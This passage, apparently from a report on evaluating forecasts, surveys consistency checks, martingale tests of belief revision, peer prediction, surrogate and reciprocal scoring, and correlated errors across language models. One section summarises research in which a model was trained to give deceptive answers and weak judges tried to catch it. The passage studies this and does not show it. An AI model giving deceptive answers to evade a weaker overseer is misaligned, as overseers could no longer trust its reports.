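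Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. They started with 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had another model write negations, partitions and nested events for each, making sets of about seven questions on average. Their own method trains a small language model to read all the forecasts in a set and the reasoning behind them, then produce new forecasts. The training rewards accuracy on the original questions, penalises inconsistency across the set, and discourages large changes from the first forecasts.

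The new forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1375, down from 0.1517, an improvement of 9.3%. Violations fell by 82–90%, depending on the rule. Comparisons with other methods help to show where each improvement came from (negative figures are improvements, and negation counts as a partition into two):

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
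| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the set consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

In the last row, GPT-5.1 received each set of questions, the first forecasts and the consistency rules, but not the earlier reasoning. It removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Without the earlier reasoning, the trained model remained almost as consistent but lost about 70% of its gain in accuracy. Dropping the penalty for inconsistency left many more violations but did not significantly change the Brier score.

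Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind two conflicting forecasts allows a model to decide which one to change. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Averaging the two gives 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. Someone who reads the two rationales may find that the 50% relies on an old poll.

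That is plausible, but another of their comparisons suggests that most of the accuracy gain didn't depend on resolving such conflicts. When they trained the model on ten separate answers to the same question, with no related questions, its Brier score still improved by 8.9%. The gain seems to have come mainly from reading the reasoning and training on outcomes, which made the forecasts more consistent as a by-product.

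An inconsistency can still show an overseer where to look for a mistake. If FutureSearch's system gave an event a 9% chance of happening by 2035 and a 7% chance by 2040, at least one forecast would be wrong, and she could compare the two rationales to find out which fact one had and the other lacked. Averaging the forecasts to 8% would remove the evidence of the mistake without correcting it.

### How an ideal forecaster changes her mind

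The laws of probability also govern how forecasts change over time. A forecaster who says 7% today but expects, on average, to say 12% next year has a reason to say 12% now. If she is using her information properly, her forecast today equals the average of the forecasts she might make later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. News will move her forecast, but nobody with only the same information can predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

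In the trial example, her possible later forecasts are 22% after a success and 2% after a failure, and their average, weighted by the chance of each result, is today's 7%. If she expected to move to 30% after a success instead, the average would be 9%, and she should say 9% now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test that doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster received. They measure movement by the square of each revision, added up over time. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is also the lowest expected Brier score for an event of probability p. For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

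(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Since the expected value of p′ is p, the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and for any kind of news. In the trial example, expected movement is 0.0075, which equals the trial's value to the forecaster, calculated earlier. Uncertainty is 0.0651 before the trial and averages 0.25 × 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0576 after it, a reduction of 0.0075.

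Now suppose that a forecaster revises the cold forecast four times, from 7% to 15%, then to 5%, 12% and 6%. Her movement is

0.08² + 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.06² = 0.0249,

while her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.0651 to 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, a reduction of 0.0087. She has moved almost three times as much as the reduction in her uncertainty would justify on average. She seems to have overreacted to each piece of news and then taken it back.

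But an ideal forecaster could have produced the same path. The two measures are equal only on average, as Augenblick and Rabin illustrate with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, with a movement of 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, with a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, though no single path has that value.

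A single path can be suspicious only if its movement is extreme. Movement is never negative, so an ideal forecaster who starts at 7% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.0651/0.05, or about 1.3, before the question resolves. The path above has less than a fiftieth of that movement. Reaching 1.3 would take about 130 revisions of ten percentage points each.

A very steady path isn't evidence of a mistake either. Suppose an event has a 7% chance of happening by 2040 and could happen in any year, without warning. In 93 cases out of 100 it never happens, and an ideal forecast drifts down to zero by about half a point a year. The total movement is then about 0.00035, compared with a reduction of 0.0651. In the other seven cases, the forecast jumps to 100% when the event happens, which raises the average movement across all 100 cases to match the average reduction.

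### What many paths reveal

Averages over many paths are much more informative. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. That figure includes the final move from the last forecast to the outcome. Without that move, which an overseer testing open questions could not include, the excess was 32%.

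Some forecasters also seem consistently prone to excess movement. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at about 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An overseer could therefore use the test to identify forecasters who overreact to news before any of their questions resolve. The forecasters in this study were paid for taking part rather than for accuracy, so professionals might do better.

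Whether a forecast moves too much or too little suggests the cause of the error. In the simple models that Augenblick and Rabin examine, people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before show too much movement. People who underreact or who read new evidence as support for their existing view show too little, at least when the bias is strong enough. But one person can make both kinds of mistake. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in experiments and in betting and financial markets. For a forecast about 2040, most news in any one year is weak evidence, so excess movement is the more likely fault. Over a longer period, underreaction to one decisive trial could offset that excess in the total movement.

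Data from long-range forecasts accumulates slowly. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching 3 would take about 120 paths like the one from 7% to 6%, and more if the questions depend on the same news.

Some bad forecasters pass the test however much data there is. A forecaster who never revises has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so her result is exactly zero until a question resolves. The test can't distinguish her from someone who has received no news, because it doesn't measure the news. It also can't detect mistakes in revisions that start from 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. If a forecaster always begins at 50% and always rises to 75%, her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0625, although anyone could predict her next revision.

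Checking consistency between forecasts and between revisions together catches some stubborn forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that colds will halve by 2035 and a 7% chance that they will halve by 2040. If 2035 passes without a halving, her earlier forecasts imply that the chance for 2040 is now (7 − 3)/(100 − 3), or about 4.1%. If she still says 7%, she should be able to point the overseer to encouraging news that explains the difference. The overseer can make this check before the 2040 question resolves, but only after waiting nine years. Shorter steps, such as a forecast for each year, would reveal the problem sooner.

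### Language models that reason towards their first answer

A language model can also change its forecast as it reasons within a single answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those changes are predictable. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions posted on Reddit, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the proposition. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line fitted to the change in this rating against its earlier value. It should be zero for an ideal reasoner, and it is positive if high ratings tend to rise and low ratings tend to fall.

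The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions when the models reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions, it averaged about 0.03 without special instructions. At that rate, a model that starts at 80% will move about two points further upwards at each step than one that starts at 20%. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average to about 0.02, and telling them to favour their first view raised it to about 0.06.

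Higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, which is what a forecaster who always says 50% would get, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse than that. He and colleagues conclude that this entrenchment damages accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across combinations, and all of these forecasts were poor. The correlation may not hold for the systems that now match superforecasters on short questions. He and colleagues did not find the same link for forecasts of paper acceptance. On that subject, the instruction to favour the first view also produced negative scores for three of the six models, which is unexpected if the score measures entrenchment.

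The score can miss problems too. A model that raises every forecast by five points has a slope of zero, because the change doesn't depend on the starting forecast, and so does a model whose reasoning never changes its answer. The result also depends on how GPT-4o interprets unfinished reasoning, though its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

These models made roughly the opposite mistake to the human forecasters. Excess movement means forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% after a revision, while a positive Martingale Score usually means they drift further from it. The two results can't be compared directly, because the people were responding to months of news and the models to a few paragraphs of their own reasoning. He and colleagues left the effect of outside evidence for later work.

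An overseer could test that by running an AI forecaster on the same question every month, but she would have to separate revisions from random variation between runs. According to Augenblick and Rabin, independent errors with a standard deviation of σ add 2σ² to the expected excess movement of each revision. The path from 7% to 6% has an excess of 0.0162 over four revisions, which errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points would fully explain. If she averaged ten runs each month, the same errors would add only about 0.0016, and most of any remaining excess would come from how the system responds to news.

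## Peer prediction: scoring forecasts against other forecasts

An organiser with several forecasters can compare their forecasts, as Alexander did with the cold forecast, and turn the comparisons into scores. Peer prediction is a family of methods that score each report by how it relates to other people's reports, so an organiser can pay forecasters before any question resolves. These methods all rely on the idea that an informed report should help predict what other informed people will say.

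### Scoring one report against another

The name "peer prediction" comes from a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews their method and more than 25 related ones. Suppose several doctors read early data on a nasal spray that has an even chance of working. Each doctor has an 80% chance of forming a favourable opinion if the spray works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A doctor with a favourable opinion should give the spray an 80% chance of working. She should also see a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance that a colleague's opinion is favourable. If her own opinion is unfavourable, she should put the chance of a colleague's being favourable at 32%.

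The organiser does this calculation for her. She reports only "favourable" or "unfavourable", and he turns her report into a forecast, 68% or 32%, that a randomly chosen colleague will report "favourable". He then gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. If her opinion is favourable and she says so, her expected score is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. If she lies, it rises to 0.218 + (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.347. Her expected score is therefore better when she is honest, as long as her colleague is honest too, and the organiser can score her without finding out whether the spray works.

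But the doctors could do better by all saying "favourable" whatever they think. Each would then have a 68% forecast of something certain to happen, for a penalty of 0.32² = 0.102, less than half the penalty for honesty. Honesty and always saying "favourable" are both equilibria, meaning that no doctor can gain by changing strategy alone. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest reward in such schemes.

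The organiser also has to know what the doctors believed before they saw the data. Suppose one of them started 90% sure the spray works. After forming an unfavourable opinion, she still thinks there is a 69% chance that it works and a 62% chance that a colleague will be favourable. That 62% is much closer to 68% than to 32%, so she gets a better expected score by reporting "favourable".

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, lets the organiser learn those starting beliefs by asking a second question. Each doctor gives her own opinion and also predicts what share of the others will be favourable. She earns a bonus if her opinion is more common than the group predicted. If the spray works and the group is large, about 80% of the doctors will be favourable. Those doctors will predict 68%, and the rest will predict 32%, for an average of about 61%. "Favourable" is more common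 than predicted, so the doctors who gave that opinion earn the bonus. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a geometric average, but the result here is the same.) Doctors with a minority opinion can earn the bonus too, for example if 30% hold that opinion when the group predicted 15%.

The truth serum still assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs. Lehmann points out that people's starting beliefs often differ a lot in publicly available data. The method also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers. An organiser could ask whether the chance of halving colds is above or below 10%, but the answers wouldn't distinguish a forecaster who believes 7% from one who believes 1%.

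### Scoring against the crowd's average

The simplest way to score probabilities against each other would be to pay forecasters when their numbers match, but this discourages them from using anything only they know. In Lehmann's example, two strangers label the same picture and earn a reward if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

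Proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a combination of many forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome. Call this combined number m, the true probability q and the forecaster's report p. If m is right on average, meaning that its expected value is q, then

expected value of (p − m)² = (p − q)² + variance of m.

The forecaster can't affect the variance, so her best report is q, just as it is under the ordinary Brier score.

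A plain average of forecasts is usually biased towards 50%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore recommend moving it towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. A common formula averages the logarithms of the odds and doubles the result. If everybody says 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. Doubling their logarithm squares the odds to 1 to 16, so the extremised forecast is 5.9%. A forecaster who knows the formula may then report 5.9% even if she believes 20%. Lehmann says that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't fully guarantee honest reports in theory.

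Proxy scoring has done well in at least one experiment, a study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) that Lehmann reviews. It made people's forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them, and about as accurate as Brier scoring against the outcome did. Reciprocal scoring is a variant that uses a separate group's forecast as the stand-in for the outcome, and self-resolving markets use the closing price.

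### Correcting a stand-in that is sometimes wrong

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) introduced surrogate scoring, which allows the stand-in to be biased if the organiser knows how often it errs. Suppose a procedure gives a provisional verdict, Yes or No, on whether colds will halve by 2040. The verdict is wrongly Yes 10% of the time if they won't, and wrongly No 30% of the time if they will.

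The true Brier score of the 7% forecast is 0.0049 if colds don't halve and 0.8649 if they do. Scoring the forecast directly against the verdict would distort these figures. If colds don't halve, for instance, the average score would be 0.1 × 0.8649 + 0.9 × 0.0049 = 0.0909, more than eighteen times too high. The organiser instead looks for two new scores, A for a verdict of Yes and B for a verdict of No, whose averages come out right in both cases:

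0.1A + 0.9B = 0.0049 (colds don't halve)

0.7A + 0.3B = 0.8649 (colds halve)

The solution is A = 1.2949, the forecaster's score if the verdict is Yes, and B = −0.1384, her score if it is No. If colds don't halve, her expected score is 0.1 × 1.2949 − 0.9 × 0.1384 = 0.0049, the same score the real outcome would have given her.

In general, for a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b,

A = [(1 − a)(1 − p)² − bp²] / (1 − a − b)

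B = [(1 − b)p² − a(1 − p)²] / (1 − a − b).

The formulas don't work when a and b add up to 1. The verdict is then equally likely to be Yes whether or not the event happens, so it carries no information about the outcome.

Unlike a real Brier score, a surrogate score can be negative or above 1. Only the average of many surrogate scores is informative, and it takes more questions to become reliable than an average of real scores. The earlier comparison of a 7% forecaster with a 20% forecaster took about 62 questions. Surrogate scores with these error rates give the better forecaster the same average lead, but the standard deviation of the lead per question rises from 0.066 to 0.151. The comparison therefore takes about 320 questions, though the organiser can score them all today instead of waiting for them to resolve.

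### Finding the error rates without the answers

Nobody can look up the error rates of a verdict about 2040, so Liu and Chen estimate them from the forecasters' own reports, giving each question to three people. In a simplified version, suppose 20% of the events will happen, and each person, as before, says Yes to 70% of the events that will happen and 10% of those that won't. If their errors are independent, one person says Yes on 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of the questions. Two people both say Yes on 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 10.6%, and all three do on 6.9%.

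If the answers had nothing to do with the truth, two people would both say Yes on only 0.22² = 4.8% of the questions. The method assumes the extra agreement comes from the truth. With three observed frequencies, the organiser can solve for three unknowns: the share of events that will happen and the two error rates. The equations have a second solution, in which 80% of the events happen and people usually say the opposite of the truth. To rule it out, the organiser needs one more fact, such as that most of the events won't happen.

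Other methods reward the agreement directly. Correlated agreement takes how often two people give the same answer and subtracts the rate expected by chance, which for joint Yes answers here gives 10.6% − 4.8% = 5.8 points. The doctors who always say "favourable" score zero, because their actual and expected rates of agreement are both 100%. They could still cheat by coordinating on something that varies between questions, such as whether the question has an even number of words.

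### Choosing whose forecasts to average

If peer scores can identify good forecasters, an organiser can use them to improve the crowd's forecast. Wang and colleagues tried this with five peer scores: surrogate scoring, proxy scoring, correlated agreement and two other measures of agreement. They used 14 sets of human forecasts. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and others in a US government tournament, three from a later government contest, and seven from experiments at MIT. They ranked the forecasters in each set by peer score, without using outcomes. For each question, they then averaged only the forecasts of the top 10% of forecasters, or of the top ten forecasters if that was more.

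Across all 14 sets, the plain average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.145. The five selected averages scored between 0.111 and 0.115, an improvement of 21–24%. (Wang and colleagues' own figures are doubled.) The table separates the three sources, using the peer score that did best overall, determinant mutual information:

| Source of the forecasts | Plain average | Extremised average | Average of selected forecasters |
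|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Later government contest (3 sets) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| MIT experiments (7 sets) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160 |
| All 14 sets | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.111 |

On the geopolitical questions, peer scores halved the error of the plain average, but so did extremising, which needs no peer scores. In the later contest, extremising did better than peer scores. The overall advantage of peer scores over extremising comes from the MIT sets, whose questions are about existing facts, such as whether a city is its state's capital, rather than future events. The results therefore support peer scores as a safer choice when the organiser doesn't know how good the crowd is, but are weak evidence that peer scores beat simple methods at forecasting.

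The scores picked out better forecasters. The top 5% by peer score had an average Brier score of about 0.15, compared with about 0.225 for everyone. Wang and colleagues think the gains were small in the later contest because people made fewer than 40 forecasts each, too few to judge them well.

Peer scores also work only when the crowd is usually right. The majority was right on 90–96% of the Good Judgment Project's questions, but on only 62% of one MIT set. On that set, the selected averages scored between 0.261 and 0.268, worse than both the plain average (0.237) and answering 50% every time. Crowds may find questions about 2040 at least as hard as the MIT set.

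A scheme that encourages honesty in theory can still measure quality badly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, used simulations and real course data to test such schemes on students who grade one another's work. Most of the schemes measured the quality of a student's grading no better than simple baselines did, and those that measured it best were also the easiest to game. Adding a realistic statistical model of how students grade made some schemes both more accurate and harder to game. Students typically grade only three to six pieces of work per assignment, so the schemes had much less data on each student than Wang and colleagues had on most forecasters.

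### How people respond to the incentives

People paid by peer prediction have, in practice, found the dishonest equilibria that pay better. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, described in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Participants saw a private signal, chose what to report, and could see what each combination of reports would pay. Over repeated rounds, they quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. According to Lehmann, a control group on fixed pay was more honest.

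That comparison favours fixed pay, because participants had nothing to do except repeat what they had seen. Forecasting takes work, and incentives may get people to do it. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes a computer had chosen. They could do extra unpaid tasks to get evidence in the form of marbles drawn from the chosen box. People who bet on what their peers would say did more of these tasks than people with no incentive, but fewer than people who bet on the right answer. Those who did more tasks guessed better.

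In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain the scoring formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It often works. In one study, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Those told that honesty paid said 47%. This shows the effect of the announcement, which might have been the same with no scoring formula behind it. In at least one study the announcement was also false, because honest answers did not earn the highest expected reward.

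The evidence on distant events is even weaker. Mandal and colleagues (2020) tested peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but the average error in every group was larger than random guessing would have produced, so Lehmann considers the result unconvincing.

Choice-matching ties a distant question to a nearer one. In Lehmann's example, a forecaster says how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and gives the chance of a fusion milestone by 2030. Her reward depends on the accuracy of her own 2030 forecast and of the 2030 forecasts from everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic who expects other sceptics to be right about 2030 should therefore give her real view about 2100. This works only if forecasters think the answers to the two questions are related. When Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) paired spending on solar panels with spending on reforestation, only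 54% of people thought the two rose together, and up to 25% thought the opposite.

If an organiser can check even a few answers, random spot checks may work better than peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* compares many peer-prediction schemes with this simpler method, which checks each person's answer against the truth with some probability and otherwise pays a fixed amount. Spot checks gave stronger incentives for honesty while using the truth less often.

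Spot checks work only if forecasters can't tell which answers the organiser will check. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which people forecast whether thousands of social science findings would replicate, though researchers would retest only about 250. Forecasters who guess which findings those are may neglect the others, so the project also used surrogate scoring, which scores forecasts on every finding. When some questions are about 2027 and others about 2040, forecasters can tell from the dates which ones can be checked in time.

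### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question in writing. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's exact answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read receives the change in the natural logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 2% to 5%, it gains ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92, and if its answer lowers the probability from 2% to 1%, it loses 0.69. Each model's score is its average over all pairings.

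The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then scored answers with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings of the answers.

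Qiu and colleagues also claim that the method resists deception better when the models are much larger than the expert. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a strong expert can predict an answer by solving the problem itself, whereas a weak one has to rely on the other model's answer. A misleading answer therefore makes the weak expert's predictions worse and gets a lower score.

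Other results in the same paper show that size alone doesn't determine how well the method works. In one test, experts scored honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The highest success rate, 81%, came from an expert nearly five times larger than the models it scored. An expert with less than half as many parameters as the models it scored gave the honest version the higher score only 44% of the time.

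The 37,079 test questions came from collections of exam and reading-comprehension questions with known answers, so none was a forecast. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Forecasts about colds or elections involve some calculation, but they also depend on broad knowledge and judgment, where the method did worst.

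Scoring forecasts this way raises a further problem. The answers in these experiments typically ran to 300–1,000 words, and nearly all of the text the expert had to predict was reasoning. A forecast's probability takes up only a few characters, so the cold forecast's score would mostly measure how well one rationale predicts the wording of another, and changing 7% to 12% would hardly affect it. An organiser could have the expert predict only the final number, but Qiu and colleagues did not test that.

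The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share the same starting beliefs. The second drops this assumption for large groups whose beliefs vary but come from the same population. Both consider only the case where one model starts lying while the rest stay honest. When at least half of a group of four models were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Both theorems also define an honest model as one that reports its own answer, so models that all make the same mistake count as honest and aren't penalised for it.

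### When everyone shares a false belief

The methods in this section all treat agreement as a sign of knowledge, unless chance or a known bias can explain it. Suppose forecasters assess a large number of medical projects, 40% of which are well funded. Funding makes no difference, and one project in five succeeds in both groups. One forecaster knows this and gives every project a 20% chance. The others all believe that money decides success, so they give the well-funded projects 90% and the rest 10%.

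The organiser creates a stand-in outcome for each project by drawing Yes or No at random, using the probability that one of the other forecasters gave. Repeated draws for the same project agree far more often than chance would explain. The estimation method attributes this agreement to the truth, and concludes that 40% of the projects will succeed and that the stand-ins are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. In effect, it has mistaken "well funded" for "will succeed". The surrogate scores then measure how well each person predicts funding:

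| Forecaster | Average surrogate score | Average true Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that funding decides success | 0.01 | 0.362 |
| Gives every project 20% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The majority's surrogate score is nearly perfect, although its true score would have been better if it had said 50% every time. The dissenter has the best possible true score for someone who can't tell the projects apart, but her surrogate score is by far the worst. An organiser who knows only that most projects fail won't notice the mistake, because the organiser's own estimate also implies that most will fail. If the organiser knew that only about 20% succeed, they could tell that something was wrong, but not what had caused it.

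Correlated agreement would fail here too. The dissenter's answers don't vary with funding, so they match other people's no more often than chance, and she earns nothing. In the cold forecast, the shared mistake might be overlooking AI's effect on medicine. Suppose one system corrects the mistake and forecasts 12% while every other system forecasts 7%. If the organiser scores them against the plain average, that system receives a penalty of (0.12 − 0.07)² = 0.0025 and the others receive almost none.

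Forecasters who share a false belief violate the assumption that their errors are independent given the true outcome. Human crowds probably never satisfy this assumption exactly, but Wang and colleagues still got useful results. They advise caution, however, when forecasters discuss the questions beforehand or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even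 when they shared neither. Choosing the best models from rival companies may therefore not provide the independence that peer prediction needs.

Those questions weren't forecasts, but correlated errors would be about as harmful in forecasting. By the formula used earlier for related questions, if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth fewer than two independent ones. An organiser can estimate the correlation from short-term questions that have already resolved, by checking how often two systems miss in the same direction by a similar amount. If the correlation is high, a new system's agreement with the others is weak evidence of its accuracy, and its peer score deserves little weight. A low correlation is less reassuring for a forecast about 2040, because the systems could all share a false assumption, such as one about the pace of medical research, that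 doesn't affect any question resolving this year.

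## Scoring against trusted or better-informed forecasters

Peer prediction fails when most of the crowd shares a mistake, so it matters a lot whose forecasts the organiser uses in place of the outcome. The organiser can choose people with excellent records, or people who have seen more evidence than the forecaster being scored.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses forecasters who did well on earlier questions. The organiser splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other and asks each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. A forecaster earns more the closer her prediction is to that median. If she expects the other team to be careful and accurate, her best guess at its median should also be her best guess at the truth. The organiser can pay her as soon as both teams finish, even if the question is about 2040 or about a policy that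 is never adopted.

### The lazy answer

The main danger is that everyone agrees without doing any work. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If they do, none of them can gain by switching, whether that number is 500 million, 100 million or zero.

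Now suppose that Anna always works hard, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does, though not necessarily which one. They also expect anyone who works hard to arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling, so the lazy answers no longer pay. (They might still both be lazy and win nothing, since neither can win alone.)

One hard worker is enough here only because the prize requires everyone's forecasts to match. For practical use, Karger and colleagues recommend paying each forecaster by the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If one member of a twelve-person team works hard and the other eleven forecast zero, the team's median is still zero, and zero is the best answer for everyone on the other team. Forecasters therefore have a reason to work hard only if they believe that most of the other team will.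 That is easier to believe of people with proven records and reputations to protect.

Karger and colleagues also give a model of how the prize affects effort. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets an unbiased estimate of the truth with variance 1/e. She loses α times her squared distance from the truth, because she cares about being right, and π times her squared distance from the others' average, because the organiser pays for agreement. If everyone reports their own estimate, the average of a large group is very close to the truth, so both expected squared distances are about 1/e. Suppose each unit of effort costs her c. Her total loss is then

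(α + π)/e + ce,

which is lowest at e = √((α + π)/c). If π is three times α, she works twice as hard as she would without the prize.

### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved at the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID cases in India. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The Brier group learned that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. The reciprocal group learned that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a random draw decided who won. For each question, participants gave a central estimate and four other figures marking a range around it.

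The table shows each group's median error and that of the 17 superforecasters on the panel. Karger and colleagues standardised the errors so that the control group had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Lower figures are better, and the medians are all negative because a few very large errors raise the average.

| Group | Central estimates | All five figures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
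| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, both incentives clearly improved accuracy, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.40). They may not work equally well, though, because by a rough calculation from the standard errors, the results are also compatible with reciprocal scoring being worse by 0.15, most of the Brier group's lead over the control group.

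On all five figures, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03), but this measure favours narrow ranges, even when a wide one would better reflect the forecaster's uncertainty. It takes the squared distance between each figure and the outcome, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by giving her average estimate five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two, which may explain much of its advantage.

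A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. An organiser asking about 2040 can't award his panel such prizes in time. The study shows that people forecast well when trying to match an accurate panel, but not that a panel stays accurate when its pay depends only on agreement. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring, because the participants were predicting a separate and much better group instead of people like themselves. He adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently and might be better at colluding.

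The result is a little more relevant because the participants believed, from their instructions, that the superforecasters' scores would also depend on agreement with other superforecasters. They still made the effort, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 in the Brier group and 37 in the control group.

### Ranking policies that nobody can test

In their second study, Karger and colleagues paid the forecasters only for agreement. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent records spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19. They first forecast deaths in 2020 and 2021 without any sudden change in policy. They then forecast deaths in 2020 under each of 13 options, and deaths in 2021 under some of them, assuming that the government adopted the option immediately. Eleven options were single policies, such as closing schools, and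 two were bundles. The estimated number of lives an option would save is the difference between the forecasts with and without it.

The teams ranked the options similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (identical rankings would give 1). The option ranked first in their combined forecasts was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which was predicted to save more than 40,000 lives that year. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, with little or no predicted effect in 2020.

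This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. The forecasts that assumed no policy change can be compared with what happened, and they were much too low in both years. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters put the chance of more than 300,000 at about 5%, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The study had no comparison group of forecasters paid on the actual outcome, who might have done no better. The ranking could be right even if the totals were wrong.

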